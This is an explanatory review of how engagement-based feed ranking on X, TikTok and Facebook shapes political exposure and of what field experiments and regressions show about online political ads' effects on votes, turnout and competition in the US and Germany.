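Most political posts are unpaid, so their reach depends on how the platform orders each user's feed. Platforms usually score posts by the responses they predict from users, a method researchers call engagement-based ranking. On X, the score is a weighted sum of those predictions. Li and Gao distinguish the predictions, which forecast behaviour, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

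### Why an angry post can outrank a calm one

Suppose the council candidate posts a calm explanation of the new bus fares, and her rival posts that the council is robbing passengers. Readers like the explanation but have little to add to it. The accusation starts an argument, in which some people attack the council and others attack the rival. With the weights X used in 2023 and invented predictions for one user, the scores are:

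| Predicted response | Weight | Calm explanation | Angry accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5%, adds 0.068 | 3%, adds 0.405 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 2%, adds 0.020 | 3%, adds 0.030 |
| Like | 0.5 | 15%, adds 0.075 | 5%, adds 0.025 |
| Score | | 0.163 | 0.460 |

The accusation scores almost three times as high as the explanation, although the user is three times as likely to like the explanation. One expected reply adds as much to the score as 27 expected likes, whether the reply is a thank-you or an insult. With the newer reply weight of 5.0, the accusation still scores higher, at 0.205 against 0.12. X's models also predict negative feedback, such as hiding a post, which lowers the score, but a post that people want to argue with can still do well.

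The system adds up a post's weighted reactions, so a post with few replies can still score high if it gets enough likes and reposts. Li and Gao compared posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total number of reactions. Replies made up 33% of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% of those to posts linking to high-credibility sources. The low-credibility posts got more of their reactions from likes and reposts, which take one click. When Li and Gao simulated the 2023 system with different weights, the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post hardly shrank and sometimes grew.

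Data from real feeds suggest that provocation increases an account's reach. Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to label posts that stirred up controversy or conflict in Twitter feeds from February 2023. Accounts that published more of these posts gained audience in the ranked feed, while accounts that posted more about politics in general lost audience, so sober political posts were at a disadvantage on both counts. This is a correlation across 2,667 accounts, and the more provocative accounts may differ in other ways. An earlier analysis of the same feeds found that ranking favoured emotional posts and hostility towards the other political side, although users did not necessarily say they preferred such posts.

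### The X feed experiment of 2023

People choose their own feeds, so a difference in opinion between those who use a ranked feed and those who don't is weak evidence that the feed caused it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by assigning feeds at random. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. X had no part in the experiment, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

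Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. This let the researchers test the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched feeds and those who didn't.

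| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The test of switching it off had three times as many participants, so it would probably have detected a reversal of 4.7 points.

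The 4.7 points are the rise in the average score for issue priorities, from 37.8% to 42.5%, not the share of users who became Republicans. Each user could score none, one third, two thirds or all, so the average would rise this much if about one user in seven moved up one step, for example by replacing an issue that Democrats emphasise with immigration. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. That shift would take a person from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile.

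Party identification and affective polarization (the difference between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one) did not change. Republicans and independents appear to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this split reliably.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm favoured conservative content only relative to the chronological feed, as the ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

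The change in whose posts appeared was larger. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. A candidate who depends on newspapers to report her plans loses visibility under such a ranking, even if it doesn't change how often her own posts appear.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect

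During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw a very different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

The two experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. The one on Meta's platforms only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off had no measurable effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the mechanism Lum and Lazovich simulated, in which people keep following the accounts that a ranking led them to. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, and the ranked feed leads her to follow ten conservative activists as well. If she then switches to the chronological feed and everyone posts equally often, a sixth of the posts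 she sees will still come from those activists.

The data on followed accounts support this explanation. People whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds would have contained a larger share of posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. The difference was 9 percentage points, an increase of 60%. This comparison comes from the small group who ran the browser extension at the end.

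The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react more strongly to a ranked one. The users who had switched to the chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control.

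Facebook in 2020 also differed from X in 2023, and it may not have been typical even of Facebook. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a temporary measure by the company affected how much content from untrustworthy sources appeared in its ranked feed during the experiment. Nobody has published an experiment that gives a ranked Facebook feed to people who have never had one, which would settle the matter.

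Changing how X ranks posts can evidently affect how people feel about the other party, even though switching between its two standard feeds did not. In another independent experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed, and this changed how people felt about the other party.

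### Audits of X around the 2024 US election

Most other evidence comes from audits, in which researchers set up artificial accounts, called sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. Audits measure what a feed contains but not how it affects people.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 automated accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed nobody, like new users. Among the 20 authors that X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning ones received 30% of the estimated exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100 authors, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 21%. Because nobody was reading the feeds, the researchers estimated exposure by assuming that the first 20% of posts get about 70% of the attention.

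The gap disappeared for accounts that followed both sides equally, which got a roughly even mix. Accounts that followed only one side mostly received recommendations from that side. Compared with the balanced accounts, the most recommended authors gained 37% on average in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones. X's recommendations therefore leaned right by default when it had no information about a user, and otherwise mostly reinforced the user's existing leanings.

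In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, which began on election day, AI agents played 14 kinds of user and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Political posts were 14.2% more common in the ranked feed than in the feed of followed accounts (about 43.4% of posts, compared with 38.0%). Right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common (about 18.4%, compared with 14.9%), while the difference for left-leaning posts was not statistically significant (about 6.1%, compared with 6.5%). Polarizing posts, which set groups against each other, were 32.3% more common in the ranked feed.

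The ranking's effects differed between the two sides, which the averages don't show. The ranking showed left-leaning agents 22.3% more right-leaning posts and right-leaning agents 24.5% more. It also showed right-leaning agents 17.0% fewer left-leaning posts. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common in the ranked feeds of left-leaning agents, but not in those of right-leaning agents. If the ranking only gave people more of what they already liked, left-leaning agents should not have received so much extra right-leaning content.

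The chronological baseline in this audit may not be neutral. The agents chose which accounts to follow from X's suggestions, and their chronological feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. The real users in the 2023 experiment had the opposite balance. This may be partly because the two teams classified posts differently, and because X was probably full of Trump's supporters a few days after his victory. But if X's suggestions leaned right, the comparison with this baseline understates how much the platform as a whole favoured that side.

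The rightward tilt predates Musk's ownership of the platform. Huszár and colleagues found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, though not accounts at the political extremes. Around the 2022 midterms, Duskin and colleagues ran 18 artificial accounts with varied networks and also found a small shift to the right. Whom each artificial account followed affected the political slant of its feed more than the algorithm did. All 18 saw more posts by candidates in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

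### Tests in Germany

In February 2025, before Germany's federal election, the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok, X and Instagram. Its accounts followed four parties (the CDU, SPD, AfD and Greens) and their leaders, and gave posts from all four the same attention. According to Mezha.Media (2025), right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political content on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. Global Witness presents this as a problem with recommendations in *TikTok and X recommend pro-AfD content to non-partisan users* (2025).

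These shares have no baseline, so they cannot separate the effect of ranking from the supply of posts. If three-quarters of the political videos on TikTok were right-leaning, a random selection would give almost the same result. Supply probably mattered. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* describes an analysis of about 48,000 TikTok videos from the campaign, in which the AfD was the most visible party in hashtags every day. Most of this visibility came from ordinary users rather than the party's own accounts.

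*Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, Democracy Reporting International's review of tests in both countries, describes the same pattern in what users see. In a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, TikTok showed nine of 13 new accounts AfD content before any other party's, almost always from fan pages. The first posts about other parties usually came from those parties' official accounts. The ranking system has far more to choose from when a party's supporters make hundreds of videos than when a party publishes three a day.

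Global Witness tested TikTok again before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026. It created eight accounts, one for each combination of age (18 or 39), gender, and left or right interests. In the last two weeks of the campaign, each account opened 25 recommended posts a day and stayed for 30 seconds on any that an AI model judged to be about German politics or Saxony-Anhalt. Seven of the eight accounts saw more right-wing than left-wing posts, which Wannenmacher (2026) confirmed in *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* for the fact-checking site Mimikama.

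The largest gap was in the feed of the 18-year-old man with right-wing interests, who saw 64 right-wing posts and 9 left-wing ones. The 18-year-old man with left-wing interests saw 15 right-wing posts and 9 left-wing ones. Only the 18-year-old woman with left-wing interests saw more left-wing posts than right-wing ones, 19 to 3.

Global Witness's headline refers to far-right content, but its "right" category also included the centre-right CDU, the liberal FDP and the BSW, a party that combines left-wing economic policy with restrictive views on migration. Wannenmacher could not tell how many of the 64 posts were far right. He also notes that the test used only one account of each type and no account without political training. The 30-second stops may have influenced what TikTok recommended next. TikTok told Global Witness that eight automated accounts cannot reflect what its users see, that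 searching for "Sachsen-Anhalt" had already signalled an interest in politics, and that it favours no party or candidate. Global Witness replied that its accounts had searched only for the name of the state.

### How long an audit stays valid

Audits of the same platform a year apart can reach opposite results. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 tests on TikTok. Their Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content from their own side than their Democratic accounts did, according to Democracy Reporting International. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested accounts interested in US politics in September 2025 and January 2026, and found that recommendations drifted to the left. They suggest that events in the country may be the cause. Trump was in office by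 then, and perhaps his opponents had more to be angry about.

Platforms can also change their systems without telling anyone, even during a study. X did disclose that it had cut the weight its ranking gives to replies.

Artificial accounts imitate real users imperfectly. The ones Ye and colleagues created never clicked on anything, which kept clicks from skewing the comparison but left out the feedback that drives personalization in real feeds. The AI agents did react, but the researchers had told them to act at least once every five posts, and a language model may wrongly predict what a conservative pensioner would like. All of these accounts were also new. Studies of real users avoid these problems but cover fewer situations, and even the 2023 experiment included only active users of one platform in one country.

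### Engagement or design?

A feed can favour one side because its owner wants it to, or because that side's posts draw more reactions. Knowing the cause would help a losing candidate decide whether to complain or write different posts.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, takes the second view of the 2023 experiment. He argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that such content happened to be more conservative in this period. The leftward drift on TikTok and the tilt on Twitter before Musk bought it both fit this view.

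Efstratiou and colleagues found that the ranked feed gave right-leaning accounts more visibility in February 2023, but this advantage disappeared once they adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. They conclude that behaviour and attention, rather than political affiliation, probably explain the gain. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments.

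One of those adjustments, for Musk's interactions with accounts, also weakens the conclusion. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample (about 48 expected by chance) and 28 left-leaning ones (about 55 expected). If the ranking favours accounts close to him, and he prefers one side, adjusting for his interactions removes part of the bias the analysis is meant to detect. The analysis is therefore evidence against a rule that directly favours right-leaning accounts, but it does not show that the ranking was politically neutral.

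Reading the published code cannot settle this either. Morosini and colleagues note that X has not released the model's weights or the data it runs on, and that the effects auditors look for often come from what a system optimises for rather than from any line of code.

### The owner's own account

Owners influence ranking most directly by choosing the weights, but Musk can also influence it through his own posts. In a politically balanced subsample of 376 users from February 2023, his posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179. President Biden's official account, which came second in both, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked feeds. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted reached, on average, 1.5 more of the 376 users in the ranked feed than comparable accounts. That was the strongest positive association Efstratiou and colleagues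 found, although Musk may have tended to reply to accounts that were already gaining attention.

The code that Twitter published a month later contained labels for Musk's posts and for users who were Democrats or Republicans. Efstratiou and colleagues think the company probably used the labels for testing. Musk's large audience does not prove that anyone gave him a special boost, because engagement-based ranking could produce a similar result for a famous and provocative user with a huge following.

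A study by researchers at two Australian universities, summarised by Democracy Reporting International, found that views, reposts and likes of Musk's posts rose sharply compared with those of other prominent users after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but the pattern was less consistent for likes and reposts. The researchers suggest that X may have changed its algorithm. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a gunman shot at Trump on the same day and interest in Trump's allies would have surged anyway.

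In Germany, Musk's support gave the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, a large rise in engagement, much of it from English-language accounts. Two teams found that other AfD politicians did not benefit in the same way. One of the teams also looked for systematic suppression of the party's opponents and found none. An owner's attention can therefore increase engagement with a single candidate without a change to the ranking rules. Much of the extra audience may be abroad and unable to vote for her.

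Evidence of political intent is weaker for other companies, but they can still change their feeds, as Facebook's temporary measure in 2020 shows. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their feeds pose to elections, but does not require them to be politically balanced.

### When organic reach offsets a rival's money

Organic reach helps a poorer campaign most when the contest is small or the candidate is already popular. If a candidate's video gets 500,000 unpaid impressions, a rival who buys ads at $8 per thousand impressions has to spend $4,000 to match it. In a council election, that could exceed the rival's whole budget. But a candidate facing a Senate campaign that spends $1 million on online ads at the same rate would need 250 such videos to match its reach.

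Michigan Public's *Germany's far-right poised for power in state election* (2026) reported that Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's lead candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, had almost half as many TikTok followers as the state has eligible voters, though many of them presumably live elsewhere. Baack's *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (2026) reports that University of Potsdam researchers found his account by far the most visible political one on TikTok in the campaign. Rivals could not respond with TikTok ads because the platform does not accept political advertising. Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) argues that Google and Meta's withdrawal from political ads has made ranking more important in such campaigns, and that ranking rewards populism.

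Unpaid reach adds to a richer campaign's lead when money can buy what ranking rewards. Suppose the campaign spends $10,000 on ads that attract 20,000 new followers. If each follower later sees 30 of its ordinary posts, the campaign gains 600,000 impressions that would otherwise cost $4,800. It can also hire people to make more videos and test which ones get a reaction.

Feeds and ad auctions rely on the same kinds of prediction, so a candidate whose posts provoke reactions may see her unpaid posts rank higher and her ads win with lower bids. German records are consistent with this. In the 2021 federal campaign, the AfD got far more impressions per euro on Meta than the Greens, and in 2025 it was the most visible party on TikTok. These are different platforms and elections, and the AfD's active supporters may explain much of its visibility in 2025. But a party with both advantages can make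 up for a much smaller budget, while a cautious party with little money does badly in both the feed and the ad auction.

Organic and paid impressions also reach different people. The partisan accounts in Ye and colleagues' study received mostly posts from their own side, so a candidate's unpaid posts probably reach many people who already agree with her. A rival can pay to reach undecided voters, though often at a higher price. Half a million unpaid impressions among supporters may bring in donations and volunteers but reach fewer undecided voters than the rival's $4,000 in ads.

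## Effects on votes, competition and the range of views voters see

A campaign that buys more impressions than its rivals does not necessarily win more votes. Since larger parties also have more money, the most reliable evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose who sees ads.

### Six weeks without political ads

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested how political ads affect voters by removing them from people's feeds before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. From 24 September to 3 November, Meta replaced every political ad with a non-political one for a random 8,736 of the Facebook users and 10,716 of the Instagram users. For another 8,708 Facebook users, it removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted using their own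 data, such as lists of supporters. Everyone else kept the usual ads. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about ads. Meta paid for the study, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

Facebook users who kept their political ads saw 132 of them on average, often the same one several times. The median user saw about nine a week, and the top 1% saw at least 175.

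Removing the ads had no detectable effect on people's political knowledge, polarization, belief that the election was legitimate, views of Trump, political participation or turnout. For knowledge, polarization, legitimacy and participation, the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. Polarization between the parties' supporters has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the ads could have added at most about two years' worth of that growth.

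People who lost all their Facebook political ads engaged slightly more with other political content, and those who lost only the list-targeted ads reported slightly more votes for Trump, but neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. In a companion experiment, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the effects on polarization and turnout were also close to zero.

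The experiment covers only the last weeks of a race in which most people had already made up their minds. Allcott and colleagues note that ads may have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in elections that get less news coverage.

### A misprinted limit on turnout

The data rule out turnout effects greater than 0.69 percentage points, not the "0.0069 percentage points" given in the published text. In the tables of the 2025 working paper, Allcott and colleagues record turnout as 0 or 1, so the limit of 0.0069 is a proportion. No sample of this size could measure turnout as finely as the published figure implies, because 0.0069% of the 27,608 Facebook participants who completed the final survey is about two people. The text has the same error for votes. The limit of 0.027 on Trump's vote is on a scale from −1 (voted for Biden) to 1 (voted for Trump), so it means 2.7 points on the margin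 between them.

The turnout limit also holds in only one direction. Removing all political ads on Facebook lowered reported turnout by 1.2 points (confidence interval −2.7 to +0.2). By this measure, the ads did not keep many people at home, but they could have brought up to 2.7% of users to the polls. In official voting records, by contrast, people who saw the ads were 0.9 points less likely to vote (interval −3.2 to +1.3). Together, the two estimates suggest an effect near zero, but the experiment cannot exclude a change of about a point.

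### €4 a vote in Germany

Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2025) reached a very different conclusion about the 2021 German federal election in *The role of social media ads for election outcomes*. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, and the study looks at the candidate vote. It covers all 1,785 constituency candidates of the six main parties. They ran 21,641 ads on Facebook and Instagram, which cost about €1.4 million and got about 126 million impressions.

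The researchers compared candidates who had more impressions with candidates who had fewer. They adjusted for the party's vote in the constituency, the candidate's previous result, incumbency, campaign budget, team size and working time, and for lasting differences between parties and between constituencies. About 200,000 extra impressions were associated with 2.1% more votes, or about 500 votes for the average candidate. At €0.01 per impression, the ads cost €2,000, or €4 a vote. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly €3 to €8 a vote.

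An extra 500 votes for the runner-up would have changed the winner in 12 of the 299 constituencies, assuming the rival did not respond by buying more ads too.

These ads were not randomly assigned, so a candidate who buys them may also knock on more doors. Bär and colleagues found that even a hidden factor three times as strong as incumbency, or as the measures of effort, would not remove the effect. This is more reassuring about hidden effort than about popularity, because a candidate who did well in the local press that summer may have attracted both money for ads and votes. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the method groups candidates by party and six groups are very few for this method.

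### Why the two estimates differ

The German estimate of €4 a vote equals 250 votes per €1,000. The American team's best estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000, with an upper limit of 30. A net vote is a one-vote gain in a candidate's lead, so someone who votes instead of staying at home adds one, and someone who switches from the rival adds two. The German calculation assumes that all the extra votes came from other candidates. If they all came from the main rival, they would amount to 500 net votes per €1,000, making the gap even larger.

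The price of ads explains part of it. The American ads cost $25.10 per thousand impressions, about two and a half times the German price. Counting votes per thousand impressions removes this difference:

| Election | Method | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | 95% interval | CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2020, broad definition | Trial | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.75 | $25.10 |
| US president 2020, narrow definition | Trial | 0.93 | −0.05 to 1.91 | $25.10 |
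| US state legislature 2012 | Trial | 0.89 | −0.64 to 2.41 | $0.23 |
| Texas Republican primary 2014 | Trial | 0.70 | −1.81 to 3.22 | $6.61 |
| Berlin state election 2016 | Trial | 0.92 | −0.37 to 2.20 | $3.86 |
| Florida, US House 2018 | Trial | −0.38 | −16.0 to 15.2 | $5.45 |
| Mexican municipalities 2018 | Trial | 23.1 | −4.8 to 50.9 | $2.15 |
| Germany 2021 | Regression | up to 5.0 | 2.6 to 7.1 | about €10 |

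The figures for the trials come from Allcott and colleagues, who converted earlier experiments into common units. The intervals follow from their standard errors.

The first two rows use the same experiment and differ only in which ads count as presidential. The broad definition, based on the text of the ads, includes about three times as many ads as the narrow one, based on the sponsor's financial ties. The measured effect on votes is the same, so counting fewer ads gives a higher estimate of votes per ad. The upper limit rises from 30 net votes per $1,000 under the broad definition to 77 under the narrow one.

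Every trial's interval includes zero, but four of the seven estimates lie between 0.7 and 0.93 net votes per thousand impressions, so a little under one is a reasonable guess for an ordinary campaign. The Berlin trial is the most useful comparison for the German regression. The centre-right CDU bought Facebook and Google ads in randomly chosen postal districts, and Anselm Hager, who ran the trial, put the cost at €7.50 a vote, not far from the regression's €4. But the Berlin ads were much cheaper per impression, and the regression gives about five times as many votes per impression as the trial. Confounding probably explains some of that difference.

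The kind of race may explain some of the remaining differences between the estimates. By October 2020 nearly every American had an opinion of Donald Trump, while many Germans could not have named their local candidates, so an ad there could at least make a name familiar. The Mexican ads told voters how their local incumbents had performed, and that trial has by far the largest estimate, though also a very imprecise one.

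Ads in the two countries also had different purposes. In the United States, 46% of the presidential ad impressions sought donations and 26% aimed to persuade. German parties depend on public money and membership fees, and only 0.2% of their candidates' ads asked for donations. Bär and colleagues classed 38% as persuading voters and 31% as mobilising them. German candidates who relied more on persuading or mobilising ads did not win more votes.

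These rates cannot hold at every scale. At the German rate of 2.5 votes per thousand impressions, the estimated 27 million impressions in the Holborn and St Pancras by-election would have moved more than 67,000 votes in a constituency with 70,302 eligible voters. The average German constituency got about 420,000 impressions. Bär and colleagues found only weak signs that extra impressions became less effective, but they had no data on a constituency as saturated as Holborn.

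### Larger doses and narrower targets

A pollster once criticized field experiments on campaign ads as too small to find anything. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this criticism in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by testing an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. The ads targeted voters who paid little attention to politics and had no strong preference, and each person in the treatment group saw an average of 754 impressions.

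Average turnout did not change (−0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). But people who leaned towards Biden became 0.4 points more likely to vote, and people who leaned towards Trump became 0.3 points less likely. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant.

According to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, the campaign spent $4.46 on each voter it could reach. If it spent evenly, each additional Biden leaner who voted cost about $1,100. This figure is not comparable with €4 a vote, because Aggarwal and colleagues could not see whom people voted for, and the campaign mainly aimed to change voters' minds. But it does show that online ads are an expensive way to raise turnout in a presidential election.

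Smaller trials mostly found similar results. In Coppock, Green and Porter's (2022) Florida trial, ads from a Democratic-leaning group got more than 1.1 million views in randomly chosen ZIP codes. The estimated effect on Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the trial could not reliably detect a one-point effect. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials in which ads did not increase registration.

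Averages can hide effects on the people an advertiser targets. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used an app to record the ads that about 13,500 Americans received before the 2016 election. The ads included 59,771 from undisclosed sponsors that discouraged voting, for example by calling for a boycott or attacking a candidate from the voter's own side. Non-white voters in battleground states received more of them, especially in counties where minorities were the majority. Among people matched on 35 characteristics, turnout was 5.7% lower for those who had seen such an ad. A second method, which reweighted the whole sample, also found lower turnout, and Kim and colleagues describe the effect as small. The sponsors may have targeted people who were already unlikely to vote for reasons the 35 characteristics did not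 capture.

Paying someone voters trust may work better than paying for an ad. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which following online creators shifted people's partisan preferences more than well-studied campaign methods do. If that holds generally, the hired influencers that spending records often miss matter more than the ads listed in ad libraries.

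### When one side has more money

The 2020 experiment removed all political ads at once, so it does not show whether a richer campaign gains an advantage by running ten times as many ads as its opponent. The best estimates are that the ads moved Democrats 2.3 points towards Biden and Republicans 1.3 points towards Trump. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but if both are right, the two campaigns' ads largely cancelled out.

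Allcott and colleagues used this split to estimate how many net votes a campaign gains from its own spending. They estimated 14 per $1,000, so a campaign that outspends its rival by $1 million would gain 14,000 net votes, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 30,000. For television, they cite an earlier study's figure of about 6,000. Online ads may therefore be a good purchase for a campaign even though their effect on the country as a whole is too small to detect.

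Fundraising could also make a financial lead grow. The best estimate is that $1,000 of ads brought in $687 in extra donations, with an upper limit of $2,208. If the true return is above $1,000, a campaign that already has money can raise more than it spends on ads and put the donations into further advertising, but it is unclear from the data whether the return is that high.

### Challengers and small parties

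The hopeful view is that low prices open up elections to small campaigns. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) adds that new and small parties can focus on likely supporters and change their online campaigns quickly. The German prices support this view, since a candidate's ad cost €65 and got 5,844 impressions on average.

In Germany, however, incumbents and candidates with larger budgets were more likely to advertise on Meta. Candidates of the two largest parties, the SPD and CDU/CSU, got about 95 million of the 126 million impressions (75%), while the Left's candidates got 2 million. When party accounts are included, the Greens spent the most.

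In the German regression, incumbents got about 6.5% more votes than comparable challengers. If the estimate for ads is causal, a challenger could offset that with about 620,000 extra impressions, which cost €6,200, less than a third of the average candidate's budget. This rough calculation assumes that the incumbent buys no extra ads, although incumbents advertise more than challengers.

Ads also help strong candidates more in this model, because it treats the effect of ads as a percentage of a candidate's votes. For €2,000, a candidate with 50,000 votes gains 1,050 at €1.90 each, while a candidate with 5,000 votes gains 105 at €19 each. This difference comes from how the researchers set up the model, not from the data. The €4 average is therefore a poor guide to what a small party would pay per vote.

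Cheap communication might even help incumbents. *Competition, Politics, & Social Media* (Leung and Yildirim, 2020) uses a mathematical model of an incumbent who faces one or more challengers from the other side. If two challengers run, they first compete in a primary, where their supporters learn more about both. Suppose a left-wing voter rates any left-wing challenger two points above the right-wing incumbent, and news about a challenger can move that rating by three points either way. Good news raises the gap to five, but the voter already supported the challenger. Bad news lowers it to −1, and the challenger loses a vote. More publicity therefore does more harm than good to whoever wins the primary.

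In Leung and Yildirim's model, the incumbent's chance of winning rises as more challengers enter. They also argue that platforms' limits on political ads may help incumbents, because challengers lose a way to introduce themselves. The model is not based on election data, and it applies best to countries with primaries. They cite one study in support of the hopeful view. In it, Maria Petrova and others found that politicians received more donations after opening a social media account, and that newcomers accounted for most of the gain.

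The level of the election probably matters more than any of this. A council candidate's £300 buys 37,500 impressions, which would yield about 34 net votes at 0.9 per thousand impressions, or 13 at the lower American estimate. Either could decide a close ward. A presidential campaign has to move hundreds of thousands of people who already know both candidates, against a rival who is advertising just as heavily. But the council figures rely on a rate from much larger races, and no trial in the table assigned ads to both challengers and incumbents to compare their gains.

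### Whose ads voters saw

The control group in the 2020 experiment also provides the best record of the range of ads voters see, because the researchers knew the politics of the person who saw each ad. Over six weeks, the average Democrat on Facebook saw about 80 presidential ads that favoured Biden and 7 that favoured Trump. The average Republican saw about 53 for Trump and 27 for Biden. Republicans saw a more even mix partly because two-thirds of all presidential ad impressions that clearly favoured one side were pro-Democratic.

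Independents saw the fewest political ads, and people who called themselves undecided saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. Campaigns also showed ads to the other party's supporters. Those ads most often tried to persuade, while ads to a party's own supporters mostly asked for money.

One-sided ads fall well short of giving voters broad exposure to political messages. The harm measured over six weeks was small, though, since people who stopped seeing these ads became neither less polarized nor better informed. One-sided ads may still matter in other ways. For example, a Democrat who saw seven pro-Trump ads had little chance to judge what Trump was telling other voters.

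### Campaign choices or platform delivery

Much of this pattern seems to result from campaigns' own targeting choices. Between 73% and 90% of presidential ad impressions, depending on the definition, came from ads that used the campaign's own lists, its website visitors or lookalike audiences (users Facebook identifies as similar to people on a list). Allcott and colleagues infer that campaigns may have targeted their own supporters on purpose, which makes sense for ads that ask for donations.

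The 90% figure overstates how often campaigns named the people they wanted to reach. Under the working paper's narrow definition, 78% of presidential impressions came from ads that used a customer list to exclude people, while only 35% came from ads that used one to choose whom to include. Adding lookalikes (about 23%) and website visitors (about 5%) brings the second share to at most 62%. For the remaining 38% or more, the campaign described its audience in some other way, such as by place or interests, or only listed people to avoid. An exclusion list could contain opponents, which would narrow the audience to supporters, or existing donors, which would remove supporters from it.

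The ad delivery algorithm could have added its own skew, like the skew Ali and colleagues measured in 2019. Suppose a campaign asks for an audience that is 70% Democratic, and 92% of the impressions go to Democrats. The campaign is responsible for the 70% and the algorithm for the other 22 points. Allcott and colleagues published the equivalent of the 92% but not of the 70%, so outsiders can't do this subtraction for 2020, though Meta has the data to do it.

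The two causes also overlap. A campaign that asks Facebook to find donors is in effect asking for its own supporters, even if it doesn't upload a list of them. Campaigns that depend on small donations have a reason to advertise mostly to people who already agree with them, so financing rules may shape the range of ads voters see as much as any algorithm does.

### Small budgets and the other side's voters

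A poorly funded campaign's ads may never reach beyond its own supporters. How much this hurts the candidate depends on whether she needs to turn out supporters or win over opponents. A supporter who votes instead of staying home adds one net vote, while an opponent who switches adds two. If an ad were equally likely to achieve either, it would be worth paying up to twice as much to reach the opponent. But changing someone's side is surely harder than reminding a supporter to vote, so it often makes sense to buy cheap impressions among supporters.

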